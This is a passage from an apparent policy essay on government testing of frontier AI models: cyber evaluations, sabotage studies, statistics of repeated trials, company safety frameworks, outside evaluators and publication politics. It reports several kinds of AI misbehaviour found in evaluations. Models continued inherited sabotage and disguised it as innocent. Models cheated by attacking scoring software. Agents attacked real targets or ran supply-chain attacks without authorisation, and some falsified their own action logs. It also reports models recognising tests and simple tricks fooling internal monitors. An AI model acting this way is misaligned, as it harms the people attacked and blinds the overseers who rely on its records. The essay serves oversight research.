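The table also shows why governments write their own tests. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the public science questions but 19 points lower on the private programming test, a gap of about three times the statistical error. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre measured it as significantly below Opus 4.6 on the private test. Answers to public tests spread online and may end up in a model's training data, so a developer can honestly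 report a high score that overstates the model's ability.

Two weeks later, the American and British testers published a joint study of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, which was unusual timing because the public could already use the model but could not yet download it. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

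Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot then released the weights, TechInformed reported.

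GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint study, compared with 21.4% in the American report published two weeks earlier, so small differences between scores from separate publications may not mean much.

### Testing whether a model acts against its instructions

Developers increasingly use their own models to do research, including safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could make later models more dangerous, and the developer might not notice for months. UK AISI tests for this by telling a model that it is a research assistant inside an AI company and giving it a task to complete on its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this test, which the institute tried on four models, including a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5.

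The later study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), used 297 scenarios that differed in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the work would threaten the model's own continued operation. The institute tested pre-release copies of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with two older Claude models. AI graders searched the records for sabotage, and people checked their findings. None of the models sabotaged the research spontaneously.

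In a harder test, the testers had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, cut it off partway through, and presented it to the model under test as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model should detect the sabotage and correct it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. Where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

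A figure like 7% is hard to interpret. Few models will ever inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt, although this could happen in a company where several models share the same work. The institute considers this evidence less direct than the evidence from the spontaneous tests, and could not explain why Mythos Preview disguised its actions so often. I would treat the figure as a reason to examine that model more closely, not as an estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

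UK AISI has since tested for other kinds of disobedience. On 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

### What sixty failures prove

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a simulated attack, testers still can't rule out that it could succeed. A model with a small chance of success on each attempt will sometimes fail 60 times in a row.

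If p is the true chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, this is about 0.2%, so testers can safely rule that out. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, it is about 55%, so they certainly can't rule that out. The usual practice is to find the value of p at which the chance of seeing no success falls to 5%:

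(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.9%

By the statistical rule of three, if all n attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a better than 99% chance in 100. To lower the limit to 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

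The 60 attempts also have to be independent. If the scaffold has a fault that stops the model from sending files, all 60 attempts will fail for the same reason and the testers will learn almost nothing. Varying the instructions and setup between attempts helps guard against this.

The same reasoning applies to the sabotage study, which found no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. A company that gave its models 10,000 such tasks a month could then see as many as 100 cases.

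A success rate estimated from a few successes is just as uncertain. The table gives the range of true success rates that fit each result on UK AISI's simulated company network, using a standard 95% interval. The interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit for a model with no successes is a little higher than the one from the rule of three.

| Model | Completed attacks | True success rate that would fit |
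|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Mythos Preview completed the attack and Opus 4.6 did not, but these ten attempts alone are not enough to be sure that Mythos Preview was better. The stronger evidence is that it got further on average and did very well on the separate challenges.

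The number of attempts testers make affects developers' incentives as well as the test's accuracy. In a hypothetical case, officials record a finding if any attempt succeeds, a finding costs the developer $50m, and a $20m fix to the safeguards would cut an attacker's success rate from 10% to 1% per attempt. If the testers try once, the fix lowers the chance of a finding by nine percentage points and saves an expected $4.5m, so the developer won't make it. If they try ten times, the fix lowers the chance from 65% to 10% and saves about $28m, so it is worth making.

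More attempts are not always better. With 300 attempts, the testers would almost certainly break the unimproved model, but they would also break the improved one 95% of the time, so the fix would save only about $2.5m. Officials can avoid this by raising the number of successes that counts as a finding. If they required 12 successes in 300 attempts, the unimproved model would almost always produce a finding and the improved one almost never would.

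### Why a test can mislead

Tests most often understate a model's ability because the testers did not try hard enough. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this makes models look weaker than they are. On the simulated company network, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with enough money can run a model for longer. A success is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Developers, however, have a strong incentive to give more weight to failures.

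Tests can also become too easy. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest short-form tasks every time, even with the token limit, so the institute could not use them to tell whether the next model was stronger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench two months after CAISI used that benchmark to rank GLM-5.2, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. UK AISI plans to add live defenders to its simulated networks, which would make them harder and more realistic.

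Cheating distorts results in the other direction. A model may find the answer to a challenge on the internet, or attack the testers' scoring software instead of the intended target. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, UK AISI used an AI monitor to search its cyber test records and found that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests that the behaviour depends a good deal on how a developer trains its model.

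Cheating affects a test score mainly when it succeeds. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched the American centre's older records and found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on one set of hacking challenges and 4.8% on another. In the second set, models had crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified. Such solutions would inflate a score without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, and a developer facing a damaging finding would be right to object.

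Asking a model whether it cheated is not much help. The models that UK AISI questioned did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. The institute reads the records of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. This is slow, and the institute warns that pressure to produce quick results may leave evaluators too little time for it. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating the rules clearly in the task and closing loopholes before the test, which takes less work than arguing about a result afterwards.

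In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. A testing programme therefore needs strong security of its own.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In the sabotage study, UK AISI found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. This weakens the evidence from every scenario in which they behaved well, although it does not show that they changed their behaviour. The problem is more serious for tests of how a model chooses to act than for tests of what it can do, since a model that breaks into a network has shown the ability whether or not it thought the network was real. As of December 2025, the institute had not found any model deliberately underperforming unless told to. It had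 also found that its methods for detecting this became less accurate on more complex tasks, the ones governments most need to rely on.

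## Dividing the work with developers and private evaluators

The developer of a new model tests it throughout training, and private evaluators often get access shortly before launch. Government testers who have a few weeks with the model need to know what these groups have already covered and how far to trust their results.

### Company safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic's framework, for example, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the higher level could replace the rare experts without whom new weapons are hard to develop. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card*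 (2026), Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower level but not the higher one. The company was somewhat uncertain about this judgment, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable.

The developer defines the levels, runs most of the tests and decides which level a model has reached. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help experts create new biological threats, and set its own provisional thresholds after consulting outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. One test involved predicting how well altered virus shells would package, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A government scientist who preferred a threshold of 0.5 would have reached the opposite conclusion on that test.

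*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provisions for every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting provisions their peers already have.

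The frameworks did worst on some fairly basic matters. Almost none described how the company would look for dangers it had not already listed, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found similar wording about outside testing, which Anthropic promises "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

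Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could do well with a clear threshold that is far too high, or with a promise it later breaks. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model report, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The scoring also involves judgement. They ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, while two other public rankings put DeepMind ahead. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

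The scores are therefore most useful for measuring how firmly outsiders can hold a company to its commitments. This matters to government testers because a developer can hardly dispute a finding that its model has crossed a precise threshold the developer published. If the developer has only promised to act on "severe" risk, it can accept every test result and still deny that it has to do anything. A company that publishes a vague framework gains status for joining while giving up very little.

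### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, with each major new model. OpenAI's card for Astra, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests by the company and by several outside organisations, including the ones in this table.

| Tester | What it examined | Access | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking, biology, AI research, alignment, safeguards and other areas | Full, including versions trained not to refuse | Rated Astra "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology |
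| UK AISI | Attacks on forbidden targets, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring | Raw reasoning, in simulated settings | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs where the task didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 where it was ruled out |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage, in six test settings | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
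| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Versions with and without refusals, and with outer filters off for capability tests | 57.8% on a virology test, the highest it had seen |
| Irregular | Hacking of real software and hardware | Isolated test systems with no public internet | 86 of 226 challenges solved |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that try to hijack the model | A version with safeguards on | An estimated 8.5% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |

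OpenAI controlled access to Astra, set its danger ratings, decided to release it and published the card. The card did include unwelcome findings. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to think. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI, relying mainly on its own tests, nevertheless stated near the top of the card that Astra was "better aligned" than its predecessor.

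A reader can't tell from the system card what else the outside testers found or wanted to say. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes several of OpenAI's conclusions, including its claim that Astra cannot conceal reasoning inside ordinary text. But critics without access can only argue about the evidence OpenAI chose to publish.

Anthropic also ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. The company says outside evaluators' results contribute to its launch decisions. One evaluator, the non-profit METR, studies how well AI models work without human help. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI, which did not get the model before release, had tested the earlier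 Mythos 5.

### How private evaluators depend on developers

Private evaluators often have more specialised skills than a government team, but they need the developer's permission to see anything the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary users get. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and model reports did not always name them. They relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

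A developer can also control what an evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Needing a developer's approval gives an evaluator reason to write cautiously, as does the risk of losing access to the next model, though the requirement does not prove that OpenAI removed anything.

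Developers sometimes have a good reason to restrict outside tests. According to eWeek, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after failures in security controls and in its model's behaviour during testing. But a programme that relied entirely on private evaluators would stop whenever a developer paused outside tests. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, legal protections for outsiders who test models in good faith. These would help evaluators who work without an agreement, but would not give them access to an unreleased model.

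### What a government does better and worse

| | Developer | Private evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full, throughout training | What the developer allows | What the developer allows, unless a law requires more |
| Knowledge of attackers | Its own users and security staff | Specialist expertise | Classified intelligence as well |
| Source of money | Its own revenue and investors | Developers, donors or other clients | Taxpayers |
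| View of rivals' unreleased models | None | Those of developers that invite it | Those of developers with agreements |
| Main pressure | The launch date | Keeping access and income | Keeping access and satisfying ministers |

A government's clearest advantage is its access to classified information. A government biologist with security clearance may know which step made a past weapons programme fail, and can test whether a model helps with that step. A private evaluator without this information could spend months testing a step that was never an obstacle. But officials may be unable to explain such a finding to the engineers who have to fix the model, unless some of those engineers also have clearance.

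Government testers also take no fee from the companies they test, unlike auditors under Gujarat's old system. Because they see models from several companies, they can compare them using the same tests, as UK AISI did in its trends report. Private evaluators can do this too, but only where they have similar access to each model. Apollo could not see the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with those of the older GPT-5.5.

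Governments have more trouble with staffing. AI companies can pay experienced researchers far more than a civil service can, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise and to adapt to new kinds of model. UK AISI's quick results on Mythos suggest that a well-funded institute can keep up, but the American centre has far less money. More funding would do less to prevent political disruption. The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic disrupted British testing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

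Brundage and colleagues would have private firms do most of the auditing while governments set standards, approve auditors and punish negligence, which would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. But they also note that financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, which they blame partly on the auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would have even fewer large clients. Governments therefore have good reason to keep some testers of their own, especially for weapons and hacking, even if private firms do the rest.

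### Duplicate tests and gaps

OpenAI, Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI have all used the ExploitBench hacking test. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra's knowledge of virology, apparently with the same questions. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's test and 57.8% in SecureBio's, although the two organizations treated refusals differently.

Repeating some tests is valuable because testers make mistakes. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because OpenAI had configured the tests wrongly. But a fourth team learns little by running a public hacking test on which a model already scores 100%.

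Other dangers get much less attention. OpenAI noticed during internal testing that agents working for the same user sometimes communicated with each other, but none of the measurements of agent communication in Astra's card captured this. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely examined how a company makes safety decisions or whether its staff feel able to object. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores for finding new kinds of risk, which suggests that companies may not be filling this gap either.

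Testers may also be unable to test the version that people use. In April 2026, UK AISI found a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity method of bypassing its cyber safeguards. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

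Officials could reduce both problems by asking the developer and its private evaluators for a list of their tests before the model arrives. They could then repeat a few of those tests and spend the rest of their time on what the list doesn't cover, including a check of the final version of the model.

### Whether government tests replace company tests

Government testing could lead a developer to do less of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's tests find 60% of serious flaws, and that a small government team finds 30% of those the developer misses. Together they find 72%. If the developer cuts back in response and its own tests find only 40%, the combined figure falls to 58%, slightly less than the developer would have found without government testing. If both teams relied on the same public tests, they would also tend to miss the same flaws, and the combined figure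 would be even lower.

So far, there is little sign that the leading developers have cut back on their own testing. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, and OpenAI built several new alignment tests after Astra had finished training. But it is unclear what the companies would have done without government testers, and OpenAI had another reason to test because it had just had a serious incident at Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues expect the prospect of outside review to encourage developers to work on safety earlier. Their examples are problems that British and American testers found and developers then fixed. These are evidence that developers respond to findings, but not that they prepare better for the next test.

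A government can discourage a developer from cutting back its own testing by requiring it to hand over its results first, then repeating a random sample of the tests, like the repeat readings in Gujarat. A developer that had skipped its tests would have nothing to hand over, and one that had run them carelessly would risk an embarrassing mismatch with the government's results. This costs the government less than running every test itself, but it works only if the developer doesn't know which tests will be repeated.

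### Levels of assurance

An announcement that outsiders tested a model could refer to three days of using a chatbot or three months of working inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this difference visible. They based the proposal on a review of how AI companies use outside assessors and how other industries conduct audits.

At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as one of the first examples. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term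 goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Nobody has shown that audits at a higher level prevent more harm, and the proposal deals mainly with closed models. Several of its authors also work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo, which would gain from more demand for audits. But governments could use similar levels to describe their own tests. A developer can gain status from the label "tested by the government" just by taking part. If the government also stated the level, customers would at least know how thorough the testing was, though they would still need to know what the testers found.

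### Assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues (September 2026) consider having independent assessors work inside a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. They draw on two early trials and on practice in industries such as banking and nuclear power, where inspectors already work on site.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. By changing one software setting, METR could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed the work of subordinate agents entirely, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when they had been warned about those tricks. METR called the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider testing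 the finished model would have been unlikely to find it.

The second trial followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and 1.2 million message-board entries, using about $400,000 of computing credits for AI-assisted analysis. Roughly 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In about 7% of the records they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the log of their own actions. The assessors could not question the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

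The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the assessors would have the final say over the text and would state whether any cuts affected their conclusions.

Two short trials can't show whether permanent assessors would stay independent of the people they work beside every day. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and those who move into company offices will have less time to test new models before release. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract might let a developer withdraw before publication. This would largely defeat the purpose, because a developer could take credit for admitting assessors and then withdraw if the findings were bad.

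Assessors inside companies could cover the internal use of models, which a government test tied to public release misses. Charnock and colleagues want these assessors to take serious concerns to the company's board first, and eventually to a government body if the company fails to act. The government would then not need staff in every developer's office, but it would still need experts who could judge the warnings.

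## Making the results believable: publication and independence

After testing a model, a government has to decide whom to tell. It can send the results to the developer alone, share them with other agencies, warn chosen partners such as banks and power companies, or publish the results. A bad result usually harms the developer more when more people see it, but wider release also increases the risk that a careless report will help attackers.

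Sharing test results only with the developer keeps attackers from learning about an unfixed flaw and makes it easier for the developer to be frank. But, as in the worked example, a private memo gives the developer little reason to act.

Sharing a bad result with other agencies lets them act on it. The cybersecurity agency can warn hospitals, and a department that was about to buy the model can choose another. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. A developer might therefore lose a contract over a result that the public never sees. But outsiders could not check whether officials had treated the developer fairly, and each additional office that receives the result could leak it.

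If a partner such as a bank learns that a new model reliably breaks into a particular kind of server, it can patch its servers before the public gets the model. It also gains an advantage over competitors that aren't told. The June order sets no public criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

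Publication reaches the customers and legislators whose opinion matters to a developer, so it does the most to give developers status for their results. It also reaches small organisations that no government would choose as partners. When AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, it advised organisations to update their software, control access and keep logs, steps even a small hospital could start that week.

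### What the June instruction stopped

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The Journal described this as a pause while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, which came amid fears that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

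The White House's statement was vaguer. Liz Huston, a spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between departments may also have contributed to the halt.

The centre still publishes some of its work, including guidance, as NIST's list of its publications shows. ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. The last practice is to share information publicly, so the NSA recommends that developers be more open than it is about its own classified tests. In NIST's *Towards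 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model helps its users.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 9 June 2026 | (The Journal reports the halt) | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model |
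| After 14 August 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for handling incidents | Guidance for developers and testers |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance for testers |

Assessments of foreign models therefore continued. The list has no assessment of an American model after June, but the halt did not interrupt a regular series, since the most recent pre-release test of an American model on the list is a joint one with the British institute from late 2024. Even before the halt, the public had seen only a small fraction of the centre's evaluations.

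Some scores for American models still reached the public because the centre uses those models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, published about five weeks after the halt, gave separate figures for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's study of Kimi K3 came out six days later, and its text gave only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which was step 28.5 of the 32-step network attack.

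The centre could have innocent reasons to treat Chinese and American developers differently. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and the centre has no confidentiality agreement with its developer, whereas American developers share unreleased models on the understanding that the government will protect their secrets. But the centre is also responsible for defending American technology against regulation abroad, which gives it a motive to publicise Chinese weaknesses and stay quiet about American ones. A foreign customer cannot tell which reason explains the difference in treatment.

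Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the party, complained in August that CAISI no longer published such findings, although Trump's AI Action Plan called for them. He also asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with developers.

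Republicans also objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross in June that public findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

### How far the security case goes

There are serious reasons to keep results secret. Criminals who read that one model is unusually good at attacking industrial equipment would know which model to try, and foreign spies would know which company's weights to steal. A report might also reveal what the government knows about weapons, because a biologist with security clearance may have chosen the test questions for secret reasons. Developers may be less open with a tester that publishes. Budd, who wanted more publication, accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology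 or tamper with the data and instructions that models receive.

These concerns justify withholding a working attack, a jailbreak or a question about a pathogen, perhaps indefinitely, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold an overall hacking score for a model that is already on sale. UK AISI has published Mythos Preview's scores, and OpenAI announced how dangerous it thought Astra was, so attackers who follow the news already have a good idea which models are strongest.

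The American government could reply that its classified tests are better than the public ones, so their scores would reveal more. That may well be true, but officials could publish less precise scores. If they publish nothing, the developer's own system card becomes the main public account of how its model did. The developer can then leave out embarrassing results, and the omission is hard to notice without government results to compare.

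### What a safe public summary could contain

The Kimi K3 study is a good starting point. The two governments published scores, margins of error, the number of attempts at the network attack and the main limits of their tests. Readers learn how capable the model is and how much to trust the result, without getting attack code or instructions for repeating an attack.

A similar summary for an unreleased American model would also need to cover what the developer did about the findings.

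| Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|
| The model's version and the dates of access | The developer's other product plans |
| The kind of access, and whether the safeguards were on | How the testers secure their systems |
| The areas tested and any important ones left out | The questions and the exact threshold |
| The number of attempts, rounded scores and a comparison with earlier models | Attack code, jailbreaks and laboratory details |
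| The number of serious findings, and how many the developer fixed | How any unfixed flaw works |
| Who could edit the summary, and what kind of material they removed | The removed material |

For an invented model, the whole thing could be quite short:

> We tested this model for 20 days in March, first without its safeguards and then with them. We tested hacking and biology but not chemistry. The model completed our simulated network attack in about 40% of 40 attempts, compared with about 10% for the developer's previous model. We found two serious weaknesses in the safeguards. The developer fixed one, which we confirmed on the final version, and released the model without fixing the other. The developer checked this text for trade secrets and asked for no other changes.

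Disclosing that a model has an unfixed weakness is awkward because it encourages people to look for the weakness. Testers could withhold this information for a fixed period, such as the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software company, and then publish it whether or not the developer has acted. The deadline would give the developer a reason to fix the weakness quickly.

Officials should publish a summary for every model they test, on a schedule they cannot easily change. If they decide case by case whether to publish, outsiders won't know whether a missing summary means a bad result was suppressed, and a developer with a bad result will lobby to keep it unpublished.

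### The framework that outsiders have not read

The administration has also kept the rules of the American scheme from the public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when agencies finished the framework in August, the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Even so, the White House refused to say what was in the framework, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

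Several groups tried to get more information. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reported that a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the White House how it assessed models and what its policy was on limiting access to them. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption or the manipulation of AI models. Those allegations are only suspicions, but the White House can't easily dispel them while it withholds the text.

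In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework contains.

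A company that has read the framework can hire staff with security clearance, set aside computing capacity for the testers and choose a launch date that allows for the 30 days. A newcomer might not learn what it needs until it asks to join. But few small developers are close to building a model that the NSA would classify as covered, and officials have reportedly said that the tests exclude open-weight models. Many of the companies that missed the preview therefore have little to prepare for.

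Reviewing the draft was probably more useful to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic than seeing the final version, because they could ask for lenient terms. They may not have asked for them, but outsiders have seen neither the draft nor the final version.

The government could publish the procedure and keep the benchmarks and the threshold in a classified annex. Developers would then know who makes each decision, how long testing lasts, how their secrets are protected and what happens after a bad result. This would address most of the coalition's complaint and would be unlikely to help an attacker.

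### Who appoints and directs the testers

Readers have little reason to believe a published result if they suspect that somebody told the testers what to find. One reason for suspicion is that the American centre's directors have not lasted long. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April 2026 after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman then became acting director while remaining head of NIST.

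On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

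A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed in a statement to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. Some people outside the government also think the arrangement might help the centre by bringing it more prominence and money.

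Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Developers also have reason to fear political interference. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If the centre reported a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, the company's customers might reasonably wonder whether the flaw was real or the report was a punishment.

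A testing body can sit close to the head of government and still publish unwelcome results. UK AISI reported Astra's unauthorised attacks two months after moving to the centre of the British government. The American arrangement is more worrying because of the people involved. Cairncross helped order the halt to publication, and the request that American testers go ahead of UK AISI reportedly came from his office. The centre's senior staff would now report to him and one other official.

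It also matters whether the centre informs the White House or takes instructions from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre whose director would warn the president and the National Security Council directly about severe threats. The memo also proposes outside checks. Congress would authorise the centre for five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review it after three years, and the National Academies would evaluate its technical rigour. Congress could go further by giving the director a fixed term and the right to publish summaries without White House approval.

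### Adding a second judge

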